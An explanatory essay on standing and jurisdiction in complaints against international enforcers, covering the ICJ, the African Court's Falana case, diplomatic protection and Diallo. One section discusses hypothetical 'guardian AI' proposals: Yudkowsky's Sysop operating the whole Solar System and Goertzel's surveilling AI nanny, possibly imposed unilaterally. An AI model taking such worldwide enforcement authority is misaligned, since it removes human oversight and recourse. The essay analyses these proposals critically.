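# Who may bring a complaint against an international enforcer: states, firms or individuals

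## What a complainant needs before a case can be heard

An international enforcer is a body, set up by several states, that can impose measures on states, firms or people, or order governments to do so. The best-known example is the UN Security Council. When it puts a person on a sanctions list, governments have to freeze that person's money. States have given such bodies a good deal of power since 1945. The UN alone runs peacekeeping operations, administers territories and imposes targeted sanctions against terrorism (Henquet, 2022, *The third-party liability of international organisations*).

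Enforcers make mistakes, and sometimes they break the law. A court can examine what they did only if somebody is entitled to complain and finds a body that can deal with the complaint. This is seldom hard in a well-run state, where a person wronged by an official can usually go to a court with power over the official's department. There is no such general court at the international level. Instead there are separate forums, each based on its own treaty or resolution and each with its own rules on who may file and against whom.

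The complainant is the party that files a complaint, and the respondent is the party it is filed against. A private party is a person, company or association, rather than a state or an international organisation. A review body is any court, tribunal, panel or ombudsperson that examines complaints about an enforcer's acts.

### Two questions of access

Before a review body examines what the enforcer did, it must decide whether the complainant may bring a case and whether it has jurisdiction over the respondent. These questions are separate. A court may accept complaints from any individual in dozens of countries but have no jurisdiction over the organisation that injured them, while another may have jurisdiction over that organisation but accept complaints only from governments.

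A complaint can fail because of who files it. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights can hear a complaint directly from an individual only if the state concerned has deposited a declaration accepting such complaints, under Article 34(6) of the protocol that set up the Court. Nigeria had not done so. Femi Falana, a human rights lawyer in Lagos, said he had tried several times to get his government to deposit one, according to the Court's judgment in his case, *Application No. 001/2011*. In February 2011 he sued the African Union instead. In June 2012 the majority held that the Court had no jurisdiction, based on Article 34(6) and Article 5(3), which provides for complaints by individuals. The African Union had made no declaration either, so the condition for direct access was not met.

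Three of the ten judges, Akuffo, Ngoepe and Thompson, dissented on this point in *Femi Falana vs The African Union*. Mutsinzi (2012), in *Femi Falana v. The African Union*, agreed with the majority that Falana should be turned away, but for a different reason. He thought the real issue was whether anyone can bring a non-state body before the Court, and he concluded that only states parties to the protocol can be respondents. On his view, a declaration from Nigeria would have made no difference to a claim against the African Union.

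*Boivin v. 34 member States of the Council of Europe*, decided in September 2008, failed only because of whom the complaint was against. The European Court of Human Rights admits complaints from individuals, and all 34 states were parties to its founding treaty. But the Court declared the complaint inadmissible because, according to its *Revised selection of cases for publication in Reports of Judgments and Decisions*, the dispute lay wholly within the internal legal system of an international organisation with a legal personality separate from that of its members. Falana, by contrast, had pursued an organisation, but in a court built for complaints against states.

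*Standing* is a particular complainant's right to have a particular complaint heard. *Admissibility* is wider and covers every condition a complaint must meet before anyone examines its substance. One such condition is the *exhaustion of local remedies*, the rule that a complainant must first try the available domestic or internal remedies, such as the courts of the state concerned or an organisation's own appeals board. *Immunity* legally protects an international organisation from suit in national courts, so even a judge willing to hear the complainant must turn the case away because of who the respondent is.

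Courts do not use the labels "jurisdiction" and "admissibility" uniformly. The African Court's majority spoke of jurisdiction, although the clauses it relied on concern who may file. The European Court spoke of inadmissibility in *Boivin*, although the problem was who the respondents were. The identities of the complainant and respondent are a safer guide than the label a court uses.

### The organisation as a legal person

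*Boivin* depended on the idea that an organisation is a legal person separate from its member states. The classic authority is the International Court of Justice's 1949 advisory opinion, *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations*. In December 1948, after a series of attacks on people working for the UN, the General Assembly asked the Court whether the UN could bring an international claim against the state responsible, both for its own loss and for the victim's.

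The judges first defined the capacity to bring a claim as the ability to use the customary methods of international law: protest, a request for an enquiry, negotiation, and submission to a tribunal where the rules allow it. States plainly have that capacity. The UN's capacity depended on whether it had rights of its own that it could ask its members to respect, and the Charter, its founding treaty, did not explicitly settle the point.

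The International Court of Justice inferred the UN's legal status from its Charter and its treaties. The Charter gave the UN its own organs and special tasks. It obliged members to assist the UN and to carry out the decisions of the Security Council, and it gave the UN legal capacity, privileges and immunities on each member's territory. The UN had also concluded treaties with its own members, including a 1946 convention on its privileges and immunities, and a treaty needs at least two parties. The Court concluded that the UN was in some respects separate from its members and was an "international person", which meant that it could hold rights and duties under international law and bring claims to defend its rights. The Court added that this did not make the UN a state, still less a "super-State".

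A state has all the rights and duties that international law recognises, while an organisation's rights and duties depend on its purposes and functions, as stated or implied in its founding documents and developed in practice. The Court reasoned that the UN needed the power to sue because it could not do its work if every claim required fifty-eight or more foreign ministries to act together.

The claim for the victim's own loss was harder, because the victim's state traditionally brings it. The judges traced that tradition to the rule that only the party owed an obligation can complain of its breach. A state that fails to protect a UN agent on duty breaks an obligation to the UN, so the UN can claim. The judges were also concerned about independence, because an agent who had to rely on his own government for protection might end up serving that government.

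The principle that a claim belongs to whoever is owed the obligation helped the UN, but it is much less favourable to private parties. Even if a trader whose account an enforcer has frozen has suffered more than anyone, under this principle she has no international claim of her own unless some rule creates an obligation towards her personally.

Another limit of the opinion is that it concerned the UN as complainant. The same reasoning implies that an organisation can also have duties, and can therefore be a respondent, but the Court created no forum for enforcing those duties. It also noted that a claim between states can go to a tribunal only if the states concerned consent.

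Seventy-five years later, the gap remains. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for writing down and developing international law, now defines an international organisation as having a separate personality and at least one organ that can express a will distinct from its members'. In 2011 it completed draft articles on when organisations bear responsibility for unlawful acts. Gulati, in *The International Law Commission's Work on the Topic of The Settlement*, argues that these articles will stay largely theoretical until there is a forum in which to invoke them.

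By April 2023, the Permanent Court of Arbitration, a body in The Hague that administers arbitrations, had acted as registry for 49 claims by private parties against international organisations, according to figures Gulati cites. It had done the same for two disputes between states and organisations and three between organisations. Private parties therefore brought about nine in ten of these cases, and they are the complainants the law of 1949 helped least. The true totals are probably higher, because arbitration is often confidential and other institutions also handle it.

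### One act, several possible respondents

Separate legal personality makes it harder to bring a complaint, because several bodies usually handle a single measure and each is a different legal person.

Suppose a UN committee places a shipowner on a sanctions list, and the government of the country where she banks then orders the bank to block her account. She can point to three sorts of respondent for the loss of the use of her money: the UN, because the committee's decision counts as its act; the states that created the UN, wrote its powers and sit on its organs; and the state that ordered the bank to block the account. The International Law Association, a learned society whose 2004 report on the subject Henquet quotes at length, observed more generally that the form accountability takes depends on whether the acts or omissions in question are those of the organisation, its member states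 or third parties.

Having several possible respondents does not necessarily help her, because each has a defence. The organisation can plead immunity in national courts, and before an international human rights court it can argue that it never joined the treaty. This second defence has succeeded repeatedly in Africa. In a later case the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights followed *Falana*, held that it could receive applications only against states parties, and cited the rule in the law of treaties on organisations that are not party to a treaty. The member states can argue, as in *Boivin*, that the act was the organisation's and that the organisation is legally separate from them. The state that froze the account can argue that the Charter obliged it to carry out the Security Council's decision.

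These answers are not equally strong. *Boivin* concerned a dispute that stayed entirely inside an organisation, so it does not follow that a state escapes when its own officials have signed the freezing order. A government acting on its own territory is generally the easiest of the three to bring a case against, since it has its own courts and has usually joined human rights treaties. However, it may also have the least say over the decision. A court can order a government to release the money, but a ruling against that government alone cannot take a name off the UN's list.

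### What a guardian AI is

A guardian AI is a hypothetical AI, far more capable than people, that humanity has given limited authority to enforce a few worldwide rules. The idea dates back at least to the start of the century. Such an AI would be a new kind of international enforcer, and people it stopped or penalised would face the same two questions of access.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes a Sysop Scenario, named after the system operator who runs a shared computer, in which a superintelligent AI that wishes people well becomes the single underlying operating system for the whole Solar System. Yudkowsky argued against the alternative of many independent communities, each under its own AI. He reasoned that one of those AIs would eventually attack and absorb every community without an impregnable defence. If defences were perfect, the result could be worse, because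 nobody could help people whose rulers tortured them. A common operating system would intervene in both cases and otherwise leave people alone. A person could do as she liked with the matter she controlled until she tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, which would produce an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky thought the image childishly human. He presented the scenario as his own guess at what a benevolent AI would choose, and he accepted that certain facts would overturn it, for instance if no single entity could be trusted with power.

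Goertzel's proposal is more modest and closer to an institution. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) describes an "AI nanny" with mildly superhuman intelligence and powers of surveillance. Its purpose is to prevent the Singularity, the runaway arrival of minds vastly beyond ours, or to delay it until people understand how to bring it about well. An earlier essay, *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011), lists its features. The nanny would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a great many robots. It would stop the development of technologies that threatened its work, be strongly inhibited from changing its own goals, and have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

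Two items on that list come close to a right of complaint. The nanny would have a strong inhibition against acts that "a strong majority of humans would oppose" if they knew of them beforehand, and it would have to keep an open mind when "intelligent, thoughtful humans" suggested that it was misreading its goals. Neither would help a lone complainant much. A majority may be content to see one firm's laboratory shut by mistake, and the nanny itself would estimate what the majority thought. Goertzel names no body outside the AI to receive the suggestions, and he does not say who decides which humans are thoughtful enough. Yudkowsky's account of the Sysop likewise includes no procedure for a user who believes that the error message was wrong. Both men were writing about how to survive dangerous technology, so it would be unfair to expect rules of procedure from them.

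A complainant's access to a court would depend a great deal on how such a system was set up. Goertzel conceded that installing an AI nanny would need a world government, "sort of", and saw two ways to get there. The most powerful governments could cooperate more closely than they do today, or one party could build the nanny and switch it on without asking anybody. Cooperation would presumably produce a treaty, and probably an organisation, so there would be at least some possible respondents. If one party imposed the nanny, a complainant might be able to sue only that party, and only in a court it tolerated.

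No guardian AI exists, and it is uncertain whether anyone could build a safe one. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* records Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that building one would require solving most or all of the problems that stand in the way of a fully benevolent superintelligence, which a guardian AI was supposed to buy time to solve. Since there are no complaints against such a system to study, the evidence on who gets a hearing has to come from existing enforcers and from the courts and panels to which their targets have turned.

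## Courts open only to states: the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, can hear disputes on any question of international law, but Article 34(1) of its founding text, the *Statute of the International Court of Justice*, allows only states to be parties to its cases. In 1949 the judges held that the UN could bring international claims, yet the ICJ cannot hear claims brought by the UN or against it.

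### From application to judgment

All 193 UN members are automatically parties to the Court's Statute, so access is rarely the difficulty when one government wants to sue another, but consent often is. The Court cannot take up a dispute on its own initiative, and both states must have accepted its jurisdiction. The ICJ's guide for the public lists three ways to do so. Two states can agree to submit a particular dispute. They may both have joined one of the more than 300 treaties with a clause that sends disputes to the Court. Or each may have made a general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction towards any other state that has done the same. These declarations often include reservations.

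The complaining government files an application that names the respondent and the subject of the dispute. The respondent can raise preliminary objections, for instance that it never consented, that no real dispute exists or that the complainant lacks standing. If the case goes ahead, written pleadings and hearings follow. The judgment is final, but it binds only the parties, and only in that case.

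International organisations may send the judges relevant information, and the Registrar must notify an organisation when a case raises a question about the meaning of its founding treaty. A private person has neither right, although her government may take up her claim, which then becomes a dispute between states. An organisation cannot be sued even if it consents, because the Statute allows only states to be parties. Amending the Statute requires the same procedure as amending the UN Charter, so any permanent member of the Security Council could block a change.

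### Opinions that a UN body requests

The Court also gives advisory opinions, which have no formal parties. The General Assembly and the Security Council may ask it any legal question. Other UN organs and specialised agencies may ask about matters within their own activities if the Assembly has authorised them. The judges can therefore examine what an organisation has done, but only if the organisation asks. In 1962, for example, they advised on whether the costs of two peacekeeping operations counted as expenses of the UN.

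An ICJ advisory opinion is not binding in itself, but a treaty can require the parties to accept one. Under Section 30 of the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the UN, if the UN and a member state disagree over the convention's meaning or application, a UN body requests an opinion, which both sides must accept as decisive. The first such request led to the ICJ's *Difference Relating to Immunity from Legal Process of a Special Rapporteur* (1999).

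Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian jurist, was the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. In November 1995 a British magazine quoted him as saying that one Malaysian court case looked like an obvious example of "judge-choosing". Companies and lawyers filed four defamation suits against him, the largest for 100 million ringgit, about US$40 million. The UN Secretary-General certified that Cumaraswamy had spoken in the course of his mission and was therefore immune. Malaysia's government did not pass the finding to its courts. When Cumaraswamy filed it himself, a High Court judge treated it as a mere opinion. The Federal Court refused him leave to appeal and described him as "an unpaid, part-time provider of information".

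Settlement talks failed, and in August 1998 the UN's Economic and Social Council asked for an opinion. According to the ICJ's summary, the judges found by fourteen votes to one that the convention's immunity for UN experts applied to him. They also held that national courts may depart from the Secretary-General's finding only for the most compelling reasons, and that Malaysia should have told its courts about the finding. The judges said that their own role remained advisory and that the duty to accept the opinion came from section 30, a separate agreement between the UN and its members.

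Section 30 offers little to anyone with a complaint against an enforcer. It covers only differences over the 1946 convention, so a government that thinks the Security Council has frozen the wrong person's money cannot use it to contest the freezing. A government also cannot file the request itself and has to persuade an authorised UN body to do so. The firms that had sued Cumaraswamy stood to lose their cases but had no place in the proceedings.

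### Staff disputes

For decades, employment disputes reached the ICJ through requests for advisory opinions. International organisations generally have their own tribunals for staff complaints. Under Article XII of the statute of the International Labour Organization's (ILO) Administrative Tribunal, adopted in 1946, an organisation that lost a case could ask the ICJ for a binding opinion on whether the tribunal lacked jurisdiction or had made a fundamental error in its procedure. An employee who lost could not request one.

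Suedi (2025), in *Staff Members*, counts five tribunal decisions that the ICJ reviewed, two from the ILO's tribunal and three from the UN's. The UN's review procedure, introduced in 1955, was fairer in principle because staff could also request review, but a committee of member states decided which requests to send to the Court.

The unequal access troubled some judges from the start. In 1956 the majority reasoned that the inequality arose before the request reached the Court and did not affect the Court's own proceedings, so they answered the question. Judges Winiarski, Klaestad and Córdova disagreed. The issue returned in a 2012 opinion for the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances rural projects in poorer countries. The Fund had lost to a former employee before the ILO's tribunal and wanted the judgment set aside. The Court upheld the judgment. It also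 said that one might properly ask whether the 1946 system met the modern principle of equal access to courts, but that it had no power to reform the system. Judge Greenwood, writing separately, called the inequality "a fundamental flaw in the system".

Equal rights to request an opinion would not have solved the problem, because Article 34 would still have prevented the employee from appearing as a party. In 1935 the ICJ's predecessor accepted written statements from individuals in a dispute with the Free City of Danzig but refused to let them speak at the hearing. In the 2012 case the employee's statements reached the judges through the Fund, her opponent, and the Court held no hearing. Suedi concludes that the ICJ was the wrong forum for such people, although she thinks it could have done more to treat the two sides equally while it had this role.

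The General Assembly ended the UN's procedure in 1995, and the ILO repealed Article XII in June 2016. The repeal put employer and employee on an equal footing by removing the employer's recourse to the ICJ, without giving the employee any.

### Appeals from the aviation council

A state can challenge an organisation's decision more directly in civil aviation. The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, is made up of elected member states. Under Article 84 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the Council decides disputes between states about the meaning or application of that treaty, and a state that disagrees with the decision may appeal to the ICJ. The court reviews whether the Council was right, but the respondent is the other state in the dispute, and ICAO is not a party.

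The first appeal arose from a dispute in 1971, when India barred Pakistani aircraft from its airspace after hijackers had taken an Indian plane to Lahore and destroyed it. Pakistan complained to the Council, and India argued that the Council had no jurisdiction. In 1972 the ICJ accepted India's right to appeal but rejected the appeal. The judges thought this supervision benefited the organisation, since the treaties allowed the Council to find out whether it was acting within its powers. They declined to examine India's complaints about the Council's procedure because jurisdiction was an objective question of law, and procedural irregularities did not change the correct answer.

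The ICJ took the same position in its 2020 judgments. Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft in 2017. They told the Council that the real dispute was about Qatar's conduct in general, which lay outside aviation law. The Council disagreed, and the ICJ rejected their appeals.

Both rounds concerned only the Council's power to hear a case, but the appeal now pending concerns the substance. In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands brought proceedings against Russia over Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile brought down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people. Russia withdrew from the proceedings in 2024, according to Kommersant's *МИД России*, and in 2025 the Council held it responsible. Russia appealed on 18 September 2025 and filed its written case on 29 June 2026, as TASS reported in *ICAO chooses to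 simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*.

A Russian foreign ministry official said in RIA Novosti's *Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17* (2026) that the Netherlands and Australia must answer in writing before any hearing. The appeal was still open in early November 2026, when *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026), from the news agency Prime, reported what Russia hoped to prove. Both outlets are Russian and give Russia's account of the merits, but the procedural dates are unlikely to be in dispute.

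Russia complains, among other things, that Council members represent governments and are not independent judges. The 1972 reasoning, if it applied here, would make it hard for Russia to win on that ground. It may not apply, because the Council has now made findings of fact and responsibility, and a flawed procedure can distort those in a way it cannot distort a point of law. The relatives of the dead cannot be parties to the case.

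### Libya and the Security Council

In 1988 a bomb destroyed a Pan Am airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing 270 people. The United Kingdom and the United States demanded that Libya hand over two suspects. Libya replied that the 1971 Montreal Convention, a treaty on crimes against aircraft, entitled it to prosecute them itself. In March 1992 it brought the Lockerbie cases against both countries at the ICJ, relying on the treaty's disputes clause.

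Four weeks later, while the judges were considering Libya's request for interim protection, the Security Council imposed sanctions on Libya until it complied. Libya could not sue the Council, but the two respondents relied on the Council's resolution as their defence, so the judges could hardly avoid considering its effect. In April 1992 they refused interim protection. Under Article 103 of the Charter, members' duty to carry out the Council's decisions prevails over other treaties, and at that early stage the judges took this duty to cover the sanctions resolution.

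The Court nonetheless held in 1998, over the respondents' objections, that it had jurisdiction and that the claims were admissible, because Libya had filed before the Council acted and a later resolution could not undo that. It left the question of whether the resolutions had made Libya's claims pointless for its final judgment, which it never gave. The suspects stood trial before a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands, Libya reached a settlement, and the parties dropped the cases in 2003.

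The Court therefore never ruled on whether it may review a Security Council measure in a dispute between two states. To use this method, a state needs a treaty right that the measure affects, a disputes clause in that treaty, and a respondent that has accepted the clause. If it wins, the judgment binds only that respondent, and the measure stays in force for everyone else.

### Duties owed to every party

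Each of these routes assumes that the complaining state has a grievance of its own. Ethiopia and Liberia lost their case against South Africa over its rule in South West Africa, now Namibia, in 1966 because of this requirement. *Invoking State Responsibility in the Twenty-first Century* (2002) notes that the Court found they had no sufficient legal interest. The Court began to soften its position in 1970, when it acknowledged in *Barcelona Traction* that states owe some duties to all other states.

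In November 2019 The Gambia tested how far the change went by suing Myanmar under the Genocide Convention over the killing and expulsion of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The Gambia is in West Africa, and the victims were not its nationals. Myanmar objected that only an injured state could sue. It argued that the natural complainant was neighbouring Bangladesh, to which hundreds of thousands of Rohingya had fled, but Bangladesh had opted out of the convention's disputes clause.

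In *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2022), the ICJ rejected, by fifteen votes to one, the objection that a state must show a special interest to bring a complaint. The judges reasoned from the treaty's purpose that states gain nothing individually from a ban on genocide but share an interest in its observance. Each party therefore owes its obligations to all the others (obligations *erga omnes partes*), and any party may complain of a breach without showing a special interest. The victims' nationality does not matter, and the judges pointed out that victims of genocide often hold the nationality of the accused state. If complainants had to show a special interest, in many situations no state could sue.

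Myanmar had another objection, which matters for Article 34. It claimed that the real complainant was the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a body of 57 states, and that the organisation had appointed The Gambia to bring the case and paid all its legal costs. The judges unanimously rejected this objection. A state that files in its own name remains the complainant even if an organisation proposed the case and funded it. An organisation can therefore promote a case that it could not file itself, provided that a member state is willing to file in its own name and has its own right to do so.

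On 19 November 2026 the Court found Myanmar responsible for genocide by nine votes to six, its first such finding against any state. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that The Gambia may seek reparations on behalf of Rohingya victims, and that the judges ordered Myanmar to let refugees return safely and to pay compensation where it cannot restore what they lost. The judges rejected a separate claim of incitement and did not set an amount of compensation, according to the Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026). Myanmar has two years to report on the steps it has taken to comply.

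The same reasoning about who may complain applies to breaches by an international organisation, because it does not depend on the wrongdoer being a state. The International Law Commission's draft articles on organisations include a similar rule. If a group of states and organisations owe one another a duty that protects a collective interest, any of them may invoke an organisation's responsibility for breaching it.

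A state that wants to sue an international organisation at the ICJ faces two obstacles. The organisation must owe the duty in question, and organisations have seldom joined the treaties that create such duties. Even if it does, Article 34 allows only states to be parties to a case. *The Gambia v. Myanmar* widened the class of complainants but did not change this rule. A state could try suing the members that voted for an unlawful measure, but it would have to show that their own conduct broke a treaty.

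### Should governments control access?

The usual defence of a court open only to states is that it depends on governments' consent. Governments are free to choose how they settle disputes, and many would probably not accept a court that any of eight billion people could use against them. The restriction also limits the number of cases. Fifteen judges cannot hear every grievance in the world, and a foreign ministry will usually drop weak cases because it must pay for them and accept the diplomatic damage.

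Compliance, the third consideration, is less assured. The Court has no police. A winning state may ask the Security Council to enforce a judgment, but Human Rights Watch notes that the Council has never used that power. Judgments therefore depend on the losing state's cooperation and on pressure from other governments. A government may be more willing to obey a court that it helped set up and may want to use itself.

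The main objection to a court open only to states is that governments choose their cases for political reasons. Several human rights treaties allow states to bring complaints against one another, but they seldom do. *Invoking State Responsibility in the Twenty-first Century* lists only three disputes between states in which the European Court of Human Rights had reached a final decision by 2002, about half a century after its founding treaty. It also notes that individuals had brought most human rights complaints. The Rohingya got a hearing because a group of Muslim-majority states took an interest in them and one member was willing to sue, and a persecuted minority without such support might not have got one.

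Defenders of the system can answer that the 2022 judgment largely meets this point. Victims no longer need their own government or a neighbour to act, because any one of the some 150 parties to the Genocide Convention can do so. Widening access further also has dangers. The legal scholar Jonathan Charney warned in 1989 that giving outside states a much larger role "might erode, rather than enhance, obedience to the rule of law". Some of his colleagues feared a kind of international vigilantism.

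That answer is fairly good when the respondent is a state that has accepted a disputes clause, but much weaker when the complaint is about an international enforcer. The governments that would have to file are often the ones that set the enforcer up, fund it and vote on its measures. A trader whose own government proposed her for a sanctions list can hardly expect it to contest the listing, and a foreign government with no stake in her case has little reason to spend money or risk goodwill on it. Governments that decide which claims to file screen out strong claims that would embarrass them as well as weak ones.

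## When a state takes up its national's claim

Private parties cannot bring cases before the ICJ, but a government can adopt its national's claim as its own and pursue it, through negotiation or in court, against the state that injured her. This is called *diplomatic protection*, and it is the oldest international remedy for private parties.

The International Law Commission (2006) set out the rules in nineteen Articles on Diplomatic Protection. It recommended that the UN General Assembly turn them into a treaty, according to the United Nations' *Summary of the work of the commission at its fifth-eight session* (2014). No treaty has followed, but courts cite several of the Articles as existing law. The Commission acknowledged that other Articles propose new rules.

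### From the injury to the claim

Suppose a foreign government blocks a Dutch trader's account at a local bank. Under Article 1, the Netherlands can take up her case only if the blocking broke international law; her loss alone is not enough. The Dutch consulate may help her earlier, for instance by finding her a lawyer, but such help is meant mainly to prevent a wrong, while diplomatic protection seeks redress for one that has already happened.

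She must also be a Dutch national. Under Article 4, each state decides by its own law who its nationals are, within limits set by international law, and a respondent that disputes her nationality must prove its case. The best-known dispute on this point is *Nottebohm*, which the ICJ decided in 1955. Friedrich Nottebohm, a German by birth, had been based in Guatemala for about 34 years when he became a citizen of Liechtenstein in October 1939, a few weeks after war broke out in Europe. Guatemala later treated him as an enemy and seized his property. Liechtenstein sued, but the court held that Liechtenstein could not take up his claim against Guatemala because his ties to Liechtenstein were too weak.

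The International Law Commission confined the *Nottebohm* judgment to its facts, above all the contrast between Nottebohm's "extremely tenuous" ties to Liechtenstein and his very close ones to Guatemala. It rejected some lawyers' reading that every claimant state must prove a genuine link with its national. Such a test would deny protection to millions of people who have settled outside the country whose passport they hold.

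Article 5 also requires the trader to have been Dutch continuously from the date of the injury until the Netherlands officially presented the claim. In 1925 Edwin Parker, the umpire of a claims commission between the United States and Germany, warned that a looser rule risked "converting a strong nation into a claim agency" for people who changed citizenship after their injury. The Article makes an exception for someone who has lost her old nationality and gained a new one for a reason unrelated to the claim, such as marriage or the break-up of her country. Even then, her new state cannot claim against her former one for an injury she suffered as its national. In 2003 the arbitral tribunal in *Loewen* held that nationality must last until the case is decided, but the Commission thought this unfair because cases can take many years. The claim does end, however, if she becomes a national of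 the respondent state.

Under Article 6, either state of a dual national may claim against a third country, and the two may act together. Under Article 7, one of them may claim against the other only if its nationality was predominant both at the injury and at the presentation of the claim. Where the person lives, works, pays tax and went to school all help determine which nationality is predominant. Article 8 would let a state protect stateless people and refugees who live there lawfully and habitually, but an English court described the article in 2006 as "not yet part of international law".

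The state where a ship is registered, known as the flag state, can also bring a claim for the crew, whatever their nationality. In 1997 Guinea arrested the *Saiga*, a tanker registered in St Vincent and the Grenadines with a Ukrainian master and crew. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ruled in 1999 that St Vincent could seek redress for everyone aboard. The International Law Commission endorsed this practice, partly because it is far easier for one state to bring a claim than for every sailor's home state to do so. The Commission called the flag state's right a separate one, so each sailor's own government can also bring a claim.

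Before the Netherlands presents its claim, the trader must exhaust local remedies. Under Article 14 she must try every available court or administrative body that could give a binding decision, even a supreme court that chooses which appeals to hear. In those proceedings she must raise the essence of the complaint her government will later make. She need not petition an ombudsman or ask for clemency.

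Article 15 excuses an injured national from exhausting local remedies if they offer "no reasonable possibility" of effective redress. The Commission rejected a test of obvious futility as too strict on claimants and a test of poor prospects as too lenient. She is therefore not excused just because suing would be expensive or unlikely to succeed, but she need not go to a court that has no jurisdiction over the dispute or is notorious for its lack of independence. She is also excused if the respondent state causes undue delay. A further exception covers people with no relevant connection to the respondent, such as a farmer whose land is contaminated by a nuclear accident in another country. It would be harsh to make him sue in a legal system he never chose to enter.

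A state that is itself the direct victim can bring a claim before anyone has tried the local courts. Many disputes involve injury to both the state and its nationals, and under Article 14 the rule on local remedies then applies if the injury to nationals predominates. In *Elettronica Sicula* (1989), the United States argued that its claim was about Italy's breach of a treaty. The ICJ found that the alleged damage to two American companies pervaded the whole claim, so the rule applied.

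Even if the trader meets all these conditions, the Netherlands may refuse to take up the claim. Article 2 gives a state the right to exercise diplomatic protection but does not oblige it to do so. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970) the ICJ called the state the "sole judge" of whether to give protection, how much to give and when to stop, and accepted that political considerations unrelated to the case may determine its decision. Article 19 recommends only that a state give due consideration to exercising protection, especially after a significant injury.

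### Whose claim is it?

The state's freedom to refuse rests on a theory that the ICJ's predecessor stated in 1924. Mavrommatis, a Greek national, held Ottoman-era concessions for public works in Palestine. He complained that Britain, which by then governed the territory, had not respected them, and Greece sued Britain. The judges reasoned that a state taking up its subject's case is "in reality asserting its own right" to have international law respected in the treatment of its subjects.

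The theory let a government protect its nationals by treating their injuries as its own, at a time when individuals had almost no rights under international law. The International Law Commission now calls this a fiction and an exaggeration. If the injury were the state's, a change in the victim's nationality a year later should make no difference. There would also be little reason to require her to try the local courts first, or to measure the damages by what she lost. In practice, states usually withdraw a claim when the victim becomes a national of the respondent state, which makes sense only if the claim is at least partly hers.

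Other rules do follow from the fiction, and most of them favour the government. It can file late, settle for little or abandon the case, and the injured national has no international remedy against it. Occasionally the fiction helps the national. Latin American governments used to insist on the Calvo clause, a contract term by which a foreign investor gave up the protection of his own government. Capital-exporting states replied that the investor could not waive a right that belonged to his state.

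A victim's personal circumstances can therefore defeat the claim, even though she does not control it. The Commission kept the procedure because people now have many international rights but few ways to enforce them. Article 1 leaves open whether the state asserts its own right, its national's, or both.

The same ambiguity affects compensation. If the right belongs to the state, so does the money. Parker wrote in 1925 that a government has complete control over an award it receives, but that he knew of no case, absent fraud or mistake, in which a government had hesitated to pass on an award won for a named national. When governments settle many claims together for a lump sum, each victim tends to receive much less than she claimed. Article 19 recommends that states consult the injured person about the reparation and hand over the compensation, less reasonable deductions. The Commission conceded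 that states probably did not yet regard this as an obligation.

### Companies and their shareholders

Companies can also receive diplomatic protection. The main difficulty is that a company and its owners may have different nationalities. Barcelona Traction was a Canadian company that supplied electricity in Spain. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, and Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders. The ICJ dismissed the claim, holding that Spain's measures, if unlawful, had infringed the company's rights, so Canada was the state that could complain. Canada had made diplomatic representations for some years and then stopped.

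The judges gave practical reasons for excluding the shareholders' states. Investors in a foreign company take the risk that its home government will decline to act for them. Large companies have shareholders in many countries, and claims by all their governments could create confusion in international business. These are fair points, but the ruling prevented the shareholders' state from suing even though the company's home state, which had standing, had given up the claim.

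Under Article 9, a company normally has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated. But if foreigners control the company, it does no substantial business where it is registered, and its management and financial control are both in one other state, that other state may protect it instead. This prevents a company from depending entirely on a government whose only connection to it is its registration.

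Article 11 lets the shareholders' state claim for an injury to the company in two situations. The first is that the company has ceased to exist in law for a reason unrelated to the injury. Serious financial trouble is not enough, and Barcelona Traction still existed in Canada even though it was in receivership. The second is that the claim is against the state that injured the company, and that state had required the company to incorporate there as a condition of doing business. Britain argued in a dispute with Mexico that, without this exception, a government could force foreigners to set up a local company and then use its local nationality to block their governments' claims. Article 12 separately lets a state claim when the wrong affects shareholders' own rights, such as the right to a declared dividend or to vote at the general meeting.

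### Diallo's sixteen years

The International Court of Justice considered most of these rules in *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo (Republic of Guinea v. Democratic Republic of the Congo)*. Diallo, a Guinean businessman, had lived in Congo, then called Zaire, for 32 years. He ran two companies there and was trying to recover large debts that he believed they were owed by the state and by businesses it partly owned. The authorities arrested him in November 1995 and expelled him at the end of January 1996. Guinea sued in December 1998.

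In 2007 the ICJ allowed Guinea to claim for violations of Diallo's own rights, both as an individual and as a shareholder. Congo argued that he had not exhausted local remedies. The judges found that he could have asked the government to reconsider his expulsion only as a favour, which did not count as a remedy. They excluded the claims for wrongs to the two companies, which were Congolese. Guinea had asked to protect the companies in place of their own state because that state was the alleged wrongdoer, but the judges found no general rule allowing this. No one had shown that Congo had required Diallo to incorporate there, so the narrower exception in Article 11 did not apply, even if it was already law.

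The 2010 judgment on the merits narrowed the case again. The judges held that the detentions of 1995 and 1996 and the expulsion were unlawful. They refused to consider a detention in 1988 and 1989 because Guinea had raised it too late. They also found no breach of his rights as a shareholder.

Guinea then asked for more than US$11 million. In its June 2012 compensation judgment in *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo*, the International Court of Justice took no account of the companies' property. It awarded US$85,000 for psychological suffering and damage to reputation and US$10,000 for personal belongings. Guinea had put Diallo's lost earnings at almost US$6.5 million, but the court awarded nothing for them because Guinea had failed to prove any such loss.

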